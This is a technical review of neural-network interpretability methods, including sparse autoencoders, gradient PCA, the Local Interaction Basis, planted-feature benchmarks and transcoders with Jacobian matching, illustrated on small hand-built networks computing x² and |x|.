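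Latent A rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Latent B is zero until x = ½ and rises from there. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate them would probably label A "x is near ½" and B "x is near 1", and both labels would be accurate. No single latent equals x², however. The network's output is 0.5A + 0.89B, with the same weights for the mirror-image latents, and training the SAE does not produce those weights.

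The cosines with the readout direction are 0.32 for A and 0.57 for B. The value for B is the highest that any activation vector reaches for x in [−1, 1], so a latent that points towards such a vector can't have a higher cosine.

SAEs that limit the number of active latents behave in much the same way. If only one latent can be active and the decoder bias is zero, the best arrangement of two latents is one for positive x and one for negative x, which leaves 3.4% of the variance unexplained. With four latents, each side splits in two at about |x| = 0.65, and the unexplained share falls to 0.7%. More latents would divide the input range into shorter intervals, which would improve the reconstruction without bringing any latent closer to x².

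One commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* expected roughly this outcome, with five to ten latents activating to represent something as simple as x². The commenter didn't think this was a serious problem, because the latents would still be active on the inputs where the model needs x², and a researcher could find x² itself in the later computation. Both points hold in the four-neuron network, where the latents divide up the right inputs and the weights that combine them into x² come from the next layer.

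Part of the difficulty is that an SAE needs the features, each multiplied by its value, to add up to the activations. Bushnaq lists several other assumptions that researchers make about a model's features, including that a feature has a single value for each input and that projecting the activations onto a vector approximately recovers this value. The network's version of x² meets these two, because projecting the activations onto (½, ½, 1, 1) returns it. But this readout direction doesn't meet the SAE's requirement, because no multiple of it equals the activations (1, 0, ½, 0) at x = 1.

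A good reconstruction score would not reveal any of this. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex asked whether the high explained variance of SAEs shows that activations are sums of sparse features. For comparison, he used k-means clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the nearest of a fixed set of points. It explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as plain SAEs but less than better ones. He did not consider this weekend experiment evidence for or against SAEs.

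The |x| network shows how easy it is to get such a score. If we divide the range [−1, 1] into four equal intervals and replace each activation vector with the one at the midpoint of its interval, the resulting four fixed points explain 90% of the variance. This percentage would be the same if the output weights were different.

### Trial runs on trained networks

Readers of the 2025 post tried the x² example themselves, which is useful because the hand-built network might be unrepresentative. One commenter reported two dominant principal components and described the results as similar to an earlier commenter's.

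The commenter's explanation starts from a network without biases. If E is the vector of input weights, the hidden activations are

a = x · ReLU(E) for positive x, and a = |x| · ReLU(−E) for negative x

so every activation vector lies on one of two rays from the origin, however many neurons there are. PCA can't find more than two directions with any variance. The commenter checked that the two dominant components spanned approximately the same plane as ReLU(E) and ReLU(−E), and suspected that something similar happens in networks with biases. The hand calculations support this. The four-neuron and ten-neuron networks both have biases, and in each of them the top two components hold about 97% of the variance.

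A network without biases is a poor test of x² because its output can only be two straight lines that meet at the origin. The best fit to x² on [−1, 1] is then ¾|x|, with an R² of about 0.86. Adding an output bias would improve the fit to |x| − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94, but the graph would still be a V. So in a network with no hidden biases, PCA should find the feature |x|.

PCA might find the readout direction exactly. Gradient descent in small steps from near-zero weights tends to make a neuron's output weight about as large as √(w² + b²), where w is its input weight and b its bias. Suppose a network without biases computes ¾|x|, follows this rule and has only positive output weights. Its readout direction is ReLU(E) + ReLU(−E). The vectors ReLU(E) and ReLU(−E) are perpendicular, and they have the same length because the two lines in the graph of ¾|x| are equally steep. PCA's smaller component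 is therefore exactly the readout direction, as in the two-neuron network.

The rule also helps PCA on x². Rescaling each neuron of the four-neuron network to satisfy it leaves the output unchanged but raises the cosine between component 2 and the readout direction from 0.81 to 0.94. PCA measures variance, so neurons with larger activations have more influence on the components. This helps when training happens to give larger activations to the neurons with larger output weights. A researcher still has to know that component 2, not component 1, is the one to compare with the readout direction. The activations alone don't show this, because the same hidden layer with different output weights would have a different readout direction.

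These informal runs show that two components dominate, but not how close either is to the readout direction the network used, because the commenter did not report the cosine similarities.

### PCA on the gradient

The same commenter proposed a remedy, which was to run PCA on gradients instead of activations. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, that gives how fast the output changes as that neuron's activation changes. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, y = v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ + c, so the gradient is

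∂y/∂a = (v₁, …, vₙ) = v

For the four-neuron network this is (½, ½, 1, 1) at every x, and PCA returns the readout direction with a cosine of 1.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which leaves nothing here because this gradient is always the same. The researcher has to skip that step or use the gradient of the training loss instead. For a squared error (y − x²)², the gradient is 2(y − x²)v, a multiple of v whose size depends on how wrong the network is. It is zero only where the output is exactly right, which for the four-neuron network on [−1, 1] is at five points.

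The remedy's success is consistent with the claim that activations are not enough, because the remedy also uses the output weights. A reply in the thread pointed out that gradients of later quantities contain information that is not in the activations. With a single output, the output weights are the only information the remedy adds, and the researcher could have copied v from them without running PCA.

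The method still works in a deep network if the later layers use only the number v · a. Every gradient is then a multiple of v, however complicated the later computation is. The method runs into problems when the later layers use several directions.

Suppose the four-neuron hidden layer feeds two outputs, one for |x| with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and one for x² with weights (½, ½, 1, 1). The gradients now consist of these two vectors, and PCA can't return both because they aren't perpendicular. Its first component has a cosine of 0.79 with the |x| readout and 0.90 with the x² readout, and its second has cosines of 0.62 and 0.43, ignoring signs. PCA finds the plane that contains both readouts and discards the two dimensions that affect neither output, but it doesn't recover the readout directions within that plane.

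### Training an SAE on the output

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* names several existing methods that draw on later computation, among them end-to-end SAEs and joint PCA of activations and gradients. An end-to-end SAE has the usual encoder and decoder but a different training objective. During training, the researcher puts the reconstruction â back into the network in place of a and penalises the change in the network's output. For a one-output network, a simple version of the loss is

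L = E[ (v · a − v · â)² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

and here the output weights v do appear. A latent with value z and a decoder direction d of length 1 adds z(v · d) to the output. This is at most z‖v‖, and it reaches that limit only when d points along v. With a decoder bias of zero, the cheapest way to get every output right is therefore a single latent along the readout direction. On the four-neuron network its average penalty is 0.24λ, less than half that of latents A and B and their mirror images.

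The SAE therefore succeeds on x² when trained with the end-to-end loss, but this loss no longer requires the reconstruction to resemble the activations. At x = 1 the real activations are (1, 0, ½, 0), and the single latent reconstructs them as (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The output is correct, but the reconstruction has the neurons for positive and negative inputs active at the same time, which never happens in the network. The SAE recovers the function and the readout direction, but not the mechanism, which the ordinary SAE did find in the |x| network.

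Another option keeps the reconstruction objective but changes how the SAE picks its latents. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs tend to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. Component 4 of the x² network fits that description. It accounts for only 0.9% of the variance, but a unit step along it changes the output nearly three quarters as much as a unit step along component 2. Their gradient SAE allows a fixed number of active latents and uses gradients to help choose them. In language models, they found that the size of a change to the activations correlated only weakly with its effect on prediction error, while gradients predicted that effect well.

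### The Local Interaction Basis

The most developed attempt to combine PCA of activations with PCA of gradients comes from Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*. The method, LIB for short, assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so it sets superposition aside. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

1. Run PCA on the layer's activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others so that they all have the same variance.
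2. Compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to these rescaled directions, on every data point.
3. Run PCA on all these gradients without subtracting the average. Drop directions with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the rest by the size of their effect.

LIB can be worked out by hand on the four-neuron x² network. Step 1 keeps all four directions. The network has one output, so the gradient in step 2 is the same for every x, and step 3 keeps a single direction. The resulting feature equals the network's output minus its average of 3/8. LIB therefore recovers the network's version of x² exactly and discards the three perpendicular directions that PCA on the activations would have kept or ranked higher.

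Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on a harder known function, the remainder when x + y is divided by 113. They trained five small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each from a different random start. Other researchers had already found that transformers usually solve this task by turning the numbers into waves such as cos(ω(x + y)), at a few frequencies ω, and combining the waves to find the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues could therefore compare the features with an expected mechanism. A good feature should affect the output and mostly contain a single frequency.

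LIB did well at leaving out directions the network doesn't use. In the last layer examined, PCA returned many features that don't affect the output, while LIB returned none. In the middle layer, PCA returned about 14 irrelevant features and LIB returned 3 across the five networks.

LIB did not separate the frequencies clearly better than PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten features from each layer and counted those with more than 90% of their variance in one frequency. LIB and PCA tied in three of the five networks. PCA led 16 to 14 in another, and LIB led 13 to 5 in the last, which they treated as an outlier.

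The researchers also measured how simply the features interact, by removing the weakest connections between layers until accuracy fell below 99.9%. LIB always needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input. Across the layer of ordinary neurons, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two. An algorithm for grouping the features into modules separated the frequencies well in the network the researchers chose to display, but not reliably in the others.

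The two-output example helps explain this pattern. If the four-neuron layer feeds two outputs, |x| and x², LIB keeps the right two dimensions but returns the principal components of the outputs as its features. Since |x| and x² rise and fall together, these are roughly their sum and their difference. Knowing which directions matter to the next layer is enough to discard the unused ones but not to separate the used ones, which in the modular-addition networks are the different frequencies.

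LIB's clearest success on a trained network was with small image classifiers, whose mechanism was not known in advance. These networks sorted pictures into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. In each layer, LIB found one direction that carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread it over several. The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested their interpretation by setting the position along the direction to the average for the correct label. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Overwriting the direction would more likely have lowered accuracy if the direction had mainly served some other purpose.

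LIB helped little on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four LIB directions encoded a word's position in the text, but PCA found much the same thing, and a random selection of other directions was hard to interpret. The researchers thought SAE features were easier to understand. They concluded that LIB in its 2024 form was not applicable to large language models.

### Using later layers without a known answer

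The 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which came out after LIB, is cautious about the whole family of methods. In a footnote, Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that the plain version of any public technique handles all of their counterexamples.

Participants in the thread on gradient PCA were interested in attribution dictionary learning, a method for finding a dictionary in which few latents have a large estimated effect on later computation. One participant knew of nobody who had tried it on bigger models. Another had used a similar penalty in a different project and found it brittle and very hard to train, though that project had other complications and might not be a good guide to SAEs.

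More recent work also uses later layers to sort features after an activation-based method has found them. Goel, Kauvar and Turner's *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note from Anthropic's interpretability team, starts from the usual decomposition of activations into dictionary features or probe directions. They report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. On the x² network, this kind of sorting would correctly reject components 1 and 3, which have no effect on the output, and keep components 2 and 4. The researcher would still have to combine components 2 and 4 in the right proportions to get the readout direction.

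## Sparse autoencoders on data with planted features

SAEs struggled on the x² network partly because they look for features that add up to the activations, and the network's version of x² does not work that way. Researchers can remove this obstacle by making up activations that really are sums of features. They choose directions f₁, …, fₘ, usually at random and usually more of them than there are dimensions. For each data point they switch on a few of the directions, give each a positive value, and add them up:

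a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ

Most of the values c are zero for any one data point. The researchers train an SAE on many data points like this and compare its decoder directions with the planted directions.

The ground truth is the list of planted directions, which are features of the activations by construction. Usually no network is involved, so there is no function, readout direction or mechanism to recover. The test shows only whether an SAE can do the job it was designed for when its main assumption is true.

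### How to score recovery

The usual score takes each planted direction, finds the decoder direction closest to it, and records the cosine similarity of the two. The average over all planted directions is the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

where dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. Some researchers instead count the planted directions whose best cosine passes a threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.95. Either way, a useless dictionary does not score zero. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, a typical planted direction has a best cosine of about 0.34. (This calculation, like the others in this section that have no named source, is original to this report.)

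If one latent lies halfway between two perpendicular features, it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, and MMCS counts it twice. Matching latents to features one-to-one prevents this.

The sign of the cosine also matters. Many researchers ignore it, but a latent can't take negative values, so it can't represent a feature that points the opposite way. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained an SAE on a small network that stored 22 known features in eight dimensions. All 22 had a latent with an unsigned cosine of at least 0.90, but for two of them, the matching latent never switched on when the feature was present, even though the unsigned cosines were above 0.999. The network had stored each of the two opposite another feature, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair, which responded only to the other feature.

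Explained variance measures something else. It compares the reconstruction â with the activations and makes no reference to the planted directions:

EV = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − E[a]‖²

Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE with latents along (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 can reconstruct every data point exactly, so its explained variance is 1, but none of its latents has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either planted direction.

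### An early success

In 2022 it was unclear whether an SAE would find planted directions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested this in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted twice as many features as dimensions, made some features more common than others, and correlated when they appeared. They then trained a plain SAE with a ReLU and the L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁.

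With sparsity penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned decoder directions close to the planted ones. SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as planted features recovered those features almost completely, though the larger SAEs needed stronger penalties.

The same report found that when the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. Researchers can't check feature recovery in a real model, where the true features are unknown, so the team looked for other signs of whether the penalty was right. One was latents that never switch on, which suggested that the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. However, when the team tried SAEs on a small language model, the results looked different enough from those on the planted data that the team called for more experiments.

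### Did the data contain the planted features?

The L1 penalty can also favour the wrong features. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with four features in two groups, (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). Every data point contained one feature from each group, as with the coloured shapes discussed earlier. They trained a small network to compress these inputs into two dimensions and restore them, then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations. The network stored the two features of each group in opposite directions along that group's own axis.

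The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "x₁ with y₁". Changing the learning rate and the penalty over a hundredfold range rarely helped. Anders and colleagues considered this a failure because the SAEs had found four combinations instead of the four planted features.

Commenters under the post objected that the data did not contain the intended features. In one version of the experiment, the two features in a data point always had equal values, so every point lay on a diagonal. Someone who saw only those points would have no reason to prefer the axes as features. Anders agreed that that dataset's true features were not the ones the post had claimed.

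In another version the two values were independent, and the points filled a square. The SAEs found the diagonals even more consistently. A method that looks for statistically independent directions could still find the original axes, because the position along one axis is independent of the position along the other. The positions along the two diagonals depend on each other (near a corner of the square, one is large and the other has to be small). A commenter argued that these data also contained no trace of the original choice of directions because other directions could have generated the same points, which slightly overstates the case.

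But training an SAE favors latents with a small penalty, whether or not they are independent. If the values p and q are uniform between 0 and 1, latents along the axes have an average penalty of E[p + q] = 1, in units of λ. Latents along the diagonals also reconstruct every point perfectly, and their average penalty is E[√2 max(p, q)] = 0.94, which is 6% lower.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of points contained a single feature. By the same calculation, the average penalty on this data is 0.63 for the planted features and 0.77 for the diagonals. More SAEs found the planted features, but still not reliably. These failures probably come from the training process. One commenter had already noticed that the SAEs often missed the best solution to their training objective.

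Before attributing a failed planted-feature test to the SAE, the tester should compare the loss of the planted dictionary with that of the learned one. If the planted dictionary has the higher loss, better training won't recover the planted features, because they don't minimize the objective.

### Right directions, wrong values

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They prove that if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the planted directions are an optimal dictionary. Even with those directions, the SAE can get the feature values badly wrong.

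In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which produce the activations (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it recovers the second feature at a fifth of its true value and misses the third. Explained variance doesn't reveal the error, because the returned values reconstruct the activations perfectly. No other method could do better from this data point alone, because the activations contain only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8.

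In another example, the encoder causes part of the error. Three directions are 120° apart, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activations unchanged. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reconstruct the activations exactly with only two active latents, but the encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, does not find them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores directions and values separately, on planted dictionaries of up to 12,288 features. It reports that solving for the values on each data point, with the dictionary held fixed, recovers the values better.

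The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of active latents. Bal took an SAE trained with this penalty, kept the same latents active, and adjusted only their values to improve the reconstruction. The values rose by 22.5% on average. When he did the same with an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of using a penalty, the average value barely changed.

Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery, of both directions and values, is guaranteed as the features become extremely sparse. Almost every nonzero data point then contains a single feature, so it lies exactly along a planted direction and no other feature interferes with its value. SAEs can recover the directions alone from much denser data, though whether they do depends heavily on the type of SAE.

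### High explained variance, few features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test than the one from 2022. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32 to 1, and switched on about 20 at a time. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the truth. They compared four designs:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each data point.
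- BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of data points, so some can use more than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which it is zero.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the first part of the list has to reconstruct the data without the rest.

In one dataset, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies had a long tail, as researchers find in practice, ranging from about one data point in 16 to one in 316,000.

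| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. When the frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs explained about 71%, although one recovered roughly five times as many features as the others, so explained variance alone couldn't have identified the better design.

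The 7–9% figure is a little better than it sounds, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of features account for between 50% and 59% of all the occasions on which a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Weighted by how often each feature is active, the three weaker SAEs therefore found about half of the features. For someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature, though, the unweighted count is the right measure.

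Differences in feature frequency can't explain the poor result on the equal-frequency data. The objection to the composed-features experiment can't explain it either, because the TopK SAE found nearly every planted direction from the same kind of data, which three other designs failed to do. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents for every data point leaves training less room to settle on a different solution. They don't recommend TopK for real models on this basis, since its advantage disappeared when they tested it on one.

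In tests on real language models, at least one of three baselines did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs, or better, on each measure. The baselines had directions or encoder weights that were fixed at random values or kept close to them. Baseline scores were 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

Other planted tests in 2026 also show that reconstruction is a poor guide to feature recovery. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 plain SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active at a time. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary. The median best cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, compared with about 0.34 for random latents. The share of latents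 active at once was 10 to 28 times too high. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing.

This seems to contradict the 2022 result, which used the same kind of SAE. Plascencia's penalty may have been too weak. The strongest was 0.01, below the range that worked in 2022, and a weak penalty would produce too many active latents. However, the two losses may not be on the same scale, and recovery was worse at 0.01 than at 0.003. Plascencia's dictionary also had four features per dimension instead of two.

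*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic planted data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features appear together, and some appear only when a more general feature is present (as "golden retriever" requires "dog"). No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The best SAEs detected them with an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines missed detections and false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the features were readable from the activations.

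The SAE with the best reconstruction was among the worst at recovering the planted features. It used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so they overlapped more, this SAE's explained variance rose while its recovery fell. The extra flexibility of matching pursuit helped it fit the accidental overlaps between features.

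Experiments on planted data disagree about which design is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank Matryoshka first for recovery. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last, with an MMCS of 0.31 to 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over the matched pairs only, so their SAEs, which have 4,096 latents, could score 1 while missing three quarters of the features. MMCS averages over every planted feature. The training settings also differed, so the difference in scoring may not fully explain the conflicting rankings.

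### Recovery depends on the coordinates

All these tests train the SAE on the coordinates in which the researchers planted the features. With a real network, nobody knows which coordinates to use. Researchers could train an SAE on a layer's activations or on the outputs that the next weights compute from them. The choice affects the SAE's squared error, which depends on how long each direction is in those coordinates.

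When a network has several outputs, the output weights form a matrix that stretches some directions of the hidden activations more than others. Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied how much this matters in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*. They call the amounts of stretching gains. If two directions have gains of 100 and 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the outputs as an equal error in the second. Their method keeps every direction that affects the outputs but sets all the gains to 1. This loses no information, since anyone who knows the gains can restore them.

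To test it, they planted 16 random directions in eight dimensions, two active at a time, and then applied the gains. They mapped the learned directions back to the original coordinates and matched them one-to-one with the planted ones, taking sign into account. The average cosine was 0.913 when the gains were equal, and it fell steadily to 0.506 as the ratio of the largest to the smallest gain grew to 100. By a rough estimate, 16 random directions would score about 0.5, so the unequal gains had removed most of the benefit of training. Removing the gains brought the average cosine back to 0.913, as expected, because it gives the SAE exactly the data it would have had with equal gains.

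A small example shows why recovery falls. The features (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 turns them into (100, 1)/√2 and (100, −1)/√2, which are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.9998. A single latent along the first axis then reconstructs both with a relative squared error of one part in 10,000. In the original coordinates, this latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature and does not distinguish between them.

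The argument also works in reverse. If the features are perpendicular in the stretched coordinates, dividing the first coordinate by 100 turns them into (0.01, 1)/√2 and (0.01, −1)/√2. An SAE can then almost ignore the first coordinate, and it again learns directions with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true ones.

Xiao and Wilson found this reversal in a separate experiment with the ratio of gains fixed at 100. When they planted the features before the stretching, recovery was 0.836 with the gains removed and 0.503 with them left in. When they planted the features in the stretched coordinates, recovery was 0.482 with the gains removed and 0.836 with them left in. These scores are not comparable with the 0.913 from the other experiment, because this one used fewer data points and less training. Recovery was higher when the SAE worked in the coordinates where the features had been planted,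 but those coordinates could not be identified from the gains alone.

The error weighting is only part of the cause. In a further experiment with features planted before the stretching, an ordinary SAE scored 0.484 on the stretched data. Correcting the weights in the loss, but still feeding the encoder stretched data, raised the score to 0.628. Removing the stretching raised it to 0.818. The encoder evidently also learns less well from badly scaled inputs.

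It may be possible to choose coordinates without knowing the features. Xiao and Wilson fitted a simple formula to the geometry of the training data and the number of active features, then used it to predict whether removing the gains would help on new planted datasets. Its predictions were correct in all 36 cases. But all 36 came from the same family of artificial data, and in 34 of them a standard method that equalises the variance of the activations did better than removing the gains.

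None of this would help with the x² network. Its single output has a single gain, so the method would keep only the position of the activations along the readout direction. That position is already the network's output, so an SAE would have nothing to decompose.

### From planted features to a computed function

An SAE's failure on planted data is clearer evidence than its success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE which can't find linear features in data built from them is unlikely to find them in a language model. The argument is persuasive when another method succeeds on the same data, as the TopK SAE and the labelled classifiers did. It also depends on the planted data being no harder than real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they overlap and correlate.

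Success on planted data shows that an SAE can recover features from one kind of artificial data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a wide dictionary supplies candidate directions but does not establish that they are the trained model's features. For example, suppose there are 100 perpendicular planted directions and the output is the sum of their 100 values. The readout direction is then f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀₀, which has a cosine of only 0.1 with each planted direction. An SAE that recovers all 100 planted directions gets a perfect score, but none of its latents is close to the readout direction.

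The test could mislead in the same way on the x² network. If a tester treated the directions of latents A and B and their two mirror images as the planted features, an SAE that recovered those directions would get a perfect score even though it had not recovered x².

In most planted data, features switch on at least partly by chance, and a researcher can vary one while holding the others fixed. In the x² network, the single number x sets the values of all four of those latents. A dictionary of directions doesn't include that dependence, which is part of how the network computes x².

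## Transcoders that match a known function by a different mechanism

An SAE only describes activations, while a transcoder models a layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to stand in for the MLPs of language models, which are the layers made of ordinary neurons. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the layer's input x, and its output TC(x) has to match the layer's output MLP(x). Training minimises

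L = E[ ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

Each latent therefore has one direction that it reads from the layer's input and another that it writes to the output.

Researchers adopted transcoders because they make circuits much easier to trace. Following the effect of one SAE latent on another across an MLP means going through thousands of neurons, and the answer changes from input to input as different neurons switch on. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i to latent j in a later layer is

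zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is a fixed number, so it describes the connection between the two latents on every input.

But it is a connection in the transcoder, and it is evidence about the model only if the transcoder is mechanistically faithful. The first term of Dunefsky and colleagues' loss, which they call the faithfulness loss, measures only how closely the transcoder's outputs match the layer's. Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they switched from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's latents are understandable and add up to the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain, even if they make the computation hard to follow. A transcoder can be just as readable, and accurate on all its training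 data, but compute its outputs by a different mechanism from the layer's, in which case a circuit read from it would give a false account of the model.

### A transcoder on the x² network

The four-neuron x² network illustrates an advantage of transcoders. Calculations in this section without a named source are original to this report. Suppose we train a transcoder to predict the network's output y from x, with a decoder bias of zero and decoder directions of length 1. Because there is only one output, each latent can only add its value to the prediction or subtract it.

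Since y is never negative, the latents' values must add up to at least y, and they add up to exactly y only if every active latent writes +1. At x = 0 the output is zero, so every latent must be zero there. Each hinge must therefore start at zero or further out and rise away from zero. Matching the bent line then requires hinges at 0, 0, ½ and −½, with slopes of ½, ½, 1 and 1. These are the network's own four neurons, each multiplied by its output weight.

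Among the transcoders that match the output perfectly, those with the lowest average penalty, 0.375λ, have the right mechanism. The four-neuron network that computes the same line from left to right would have a penalty of 2.375λ, even if its output bias weren't penalized. An SAE on the same network instead learned latents for "x is near ½" and "x is near 1". The transcoder doesn't recover the readout direction, though, because it isn't given the hidden activations, and ReLU(x) with output weight ½ produces the same output as ReLU(2x) with output weight ¼.

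Splitting a latent into two copies, each with half the slope, changes neither the output nor the L1 penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor one latent over two. Olah found that transcoders trained with the ordinary penalty learned duplicate latents. Applying tanh to the latents' values in the penalty fixed this. Because tanh levels off, two small latents add more to the penalty than one large latent with the same total (2 tanh(½) is 0.92, while tanh(1) is 0.76), which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents.

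### A latent that memorises one data point

Olah's experiment uses many inputs at once. Each input xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder has to output |xᵢ| for every i. The known mechanism is the exact |x| network, repeated for each input.

Transcoders learned this solution by default. Almost all of their learned latents computed ReLU(xᵢ) or ReLU(−xᵢ) and wrote the result to output i.

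Olah then added a special data point,

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

and repeated it until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new latent, which added

p · ReLU(k p·x − b)

to the output, where k and b are constants. It switches on at p and writes p. The target function has no special treatment for p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original network had not. Such a "datapoint feature" isn't wrong in itself. Olah expects that language models do memorise some of their data, and a faithful transcoder of such a model should have latents that show it.

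The datapoint latent makes the transcoder sparser. At p, the correct mechanism needs three active latents with a value of 1 each. The datapoint latent produces the same output alone. If its decoder direction has length 1, its value is √3, so even the ordinary L1 penalty falls from 3λ to about 1.73λ.

To collect this saving, the transcoder has to keep the three ordinary latents switched off at p. Olah found that they had rotated so that they no longer activated there. For example, the latent

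ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃)

equals x₁ when only the first input is on and positive, but it is zero at p. The rotation has a price, because this latent also switches on when x₂ alone is on and negative, and the transcoder must either correct the mistake with another latent or live with it. So memorising p should pay only if p is common and sparsity is valuable. Olah gives the same two conditions, a repeated data point and a sparsity penalty, and found in a scan over both that their product controlled how much the transcoder memorised.

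To measure memorisation, Olah took each latent's contribution to the output at p, projected it onto the direction of p, and subtracted the latent's largest contribution to any one of the first three outputs. Negative results count as zero. A latent that writes (1, 1, 1) at p scores √3 − 1 = 0.73, and one that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero. Olah describes the measure as crude.

The altered mechanism gives wrong answers on other inputs. For example, three latents rotated as above, together with a datapoint latent that writes p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), give exactly the right output at p. But at (1, 1, 0, 0, …) they give (½, ½, 0, 0, …) instead of (1, 1, 0, 0, …). If two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are rarely on together, this mistake will add very little to the training error.

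### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of derivatives, in which row i and column j give the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For a ReLU layer it is

J(x) = Σ vᵢwᵢᵀ

summed over the neurons active at x, where wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i and vᵢ its output weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, just as it leaves the layer's output unchanged.

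In the absolute-value network, each output depends only on its own input, so the 3×3 block of its Jacobian at p for the first three inputs and outputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the hand-made transcoder above, all nine entries of that block are ones. Raising x₂ slightly would raise all three of the transcoder's outputs, but only the second of the network's. The transcoder's output at p is therefore correct, but it is computed by a different mechanism.

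Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_Transcoder‖²_F

The subscript F means that the squares of all the entries are added up, which gives 6 for the hand-made example. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises

E‖J_MLP v − J_Transcoder v‖²

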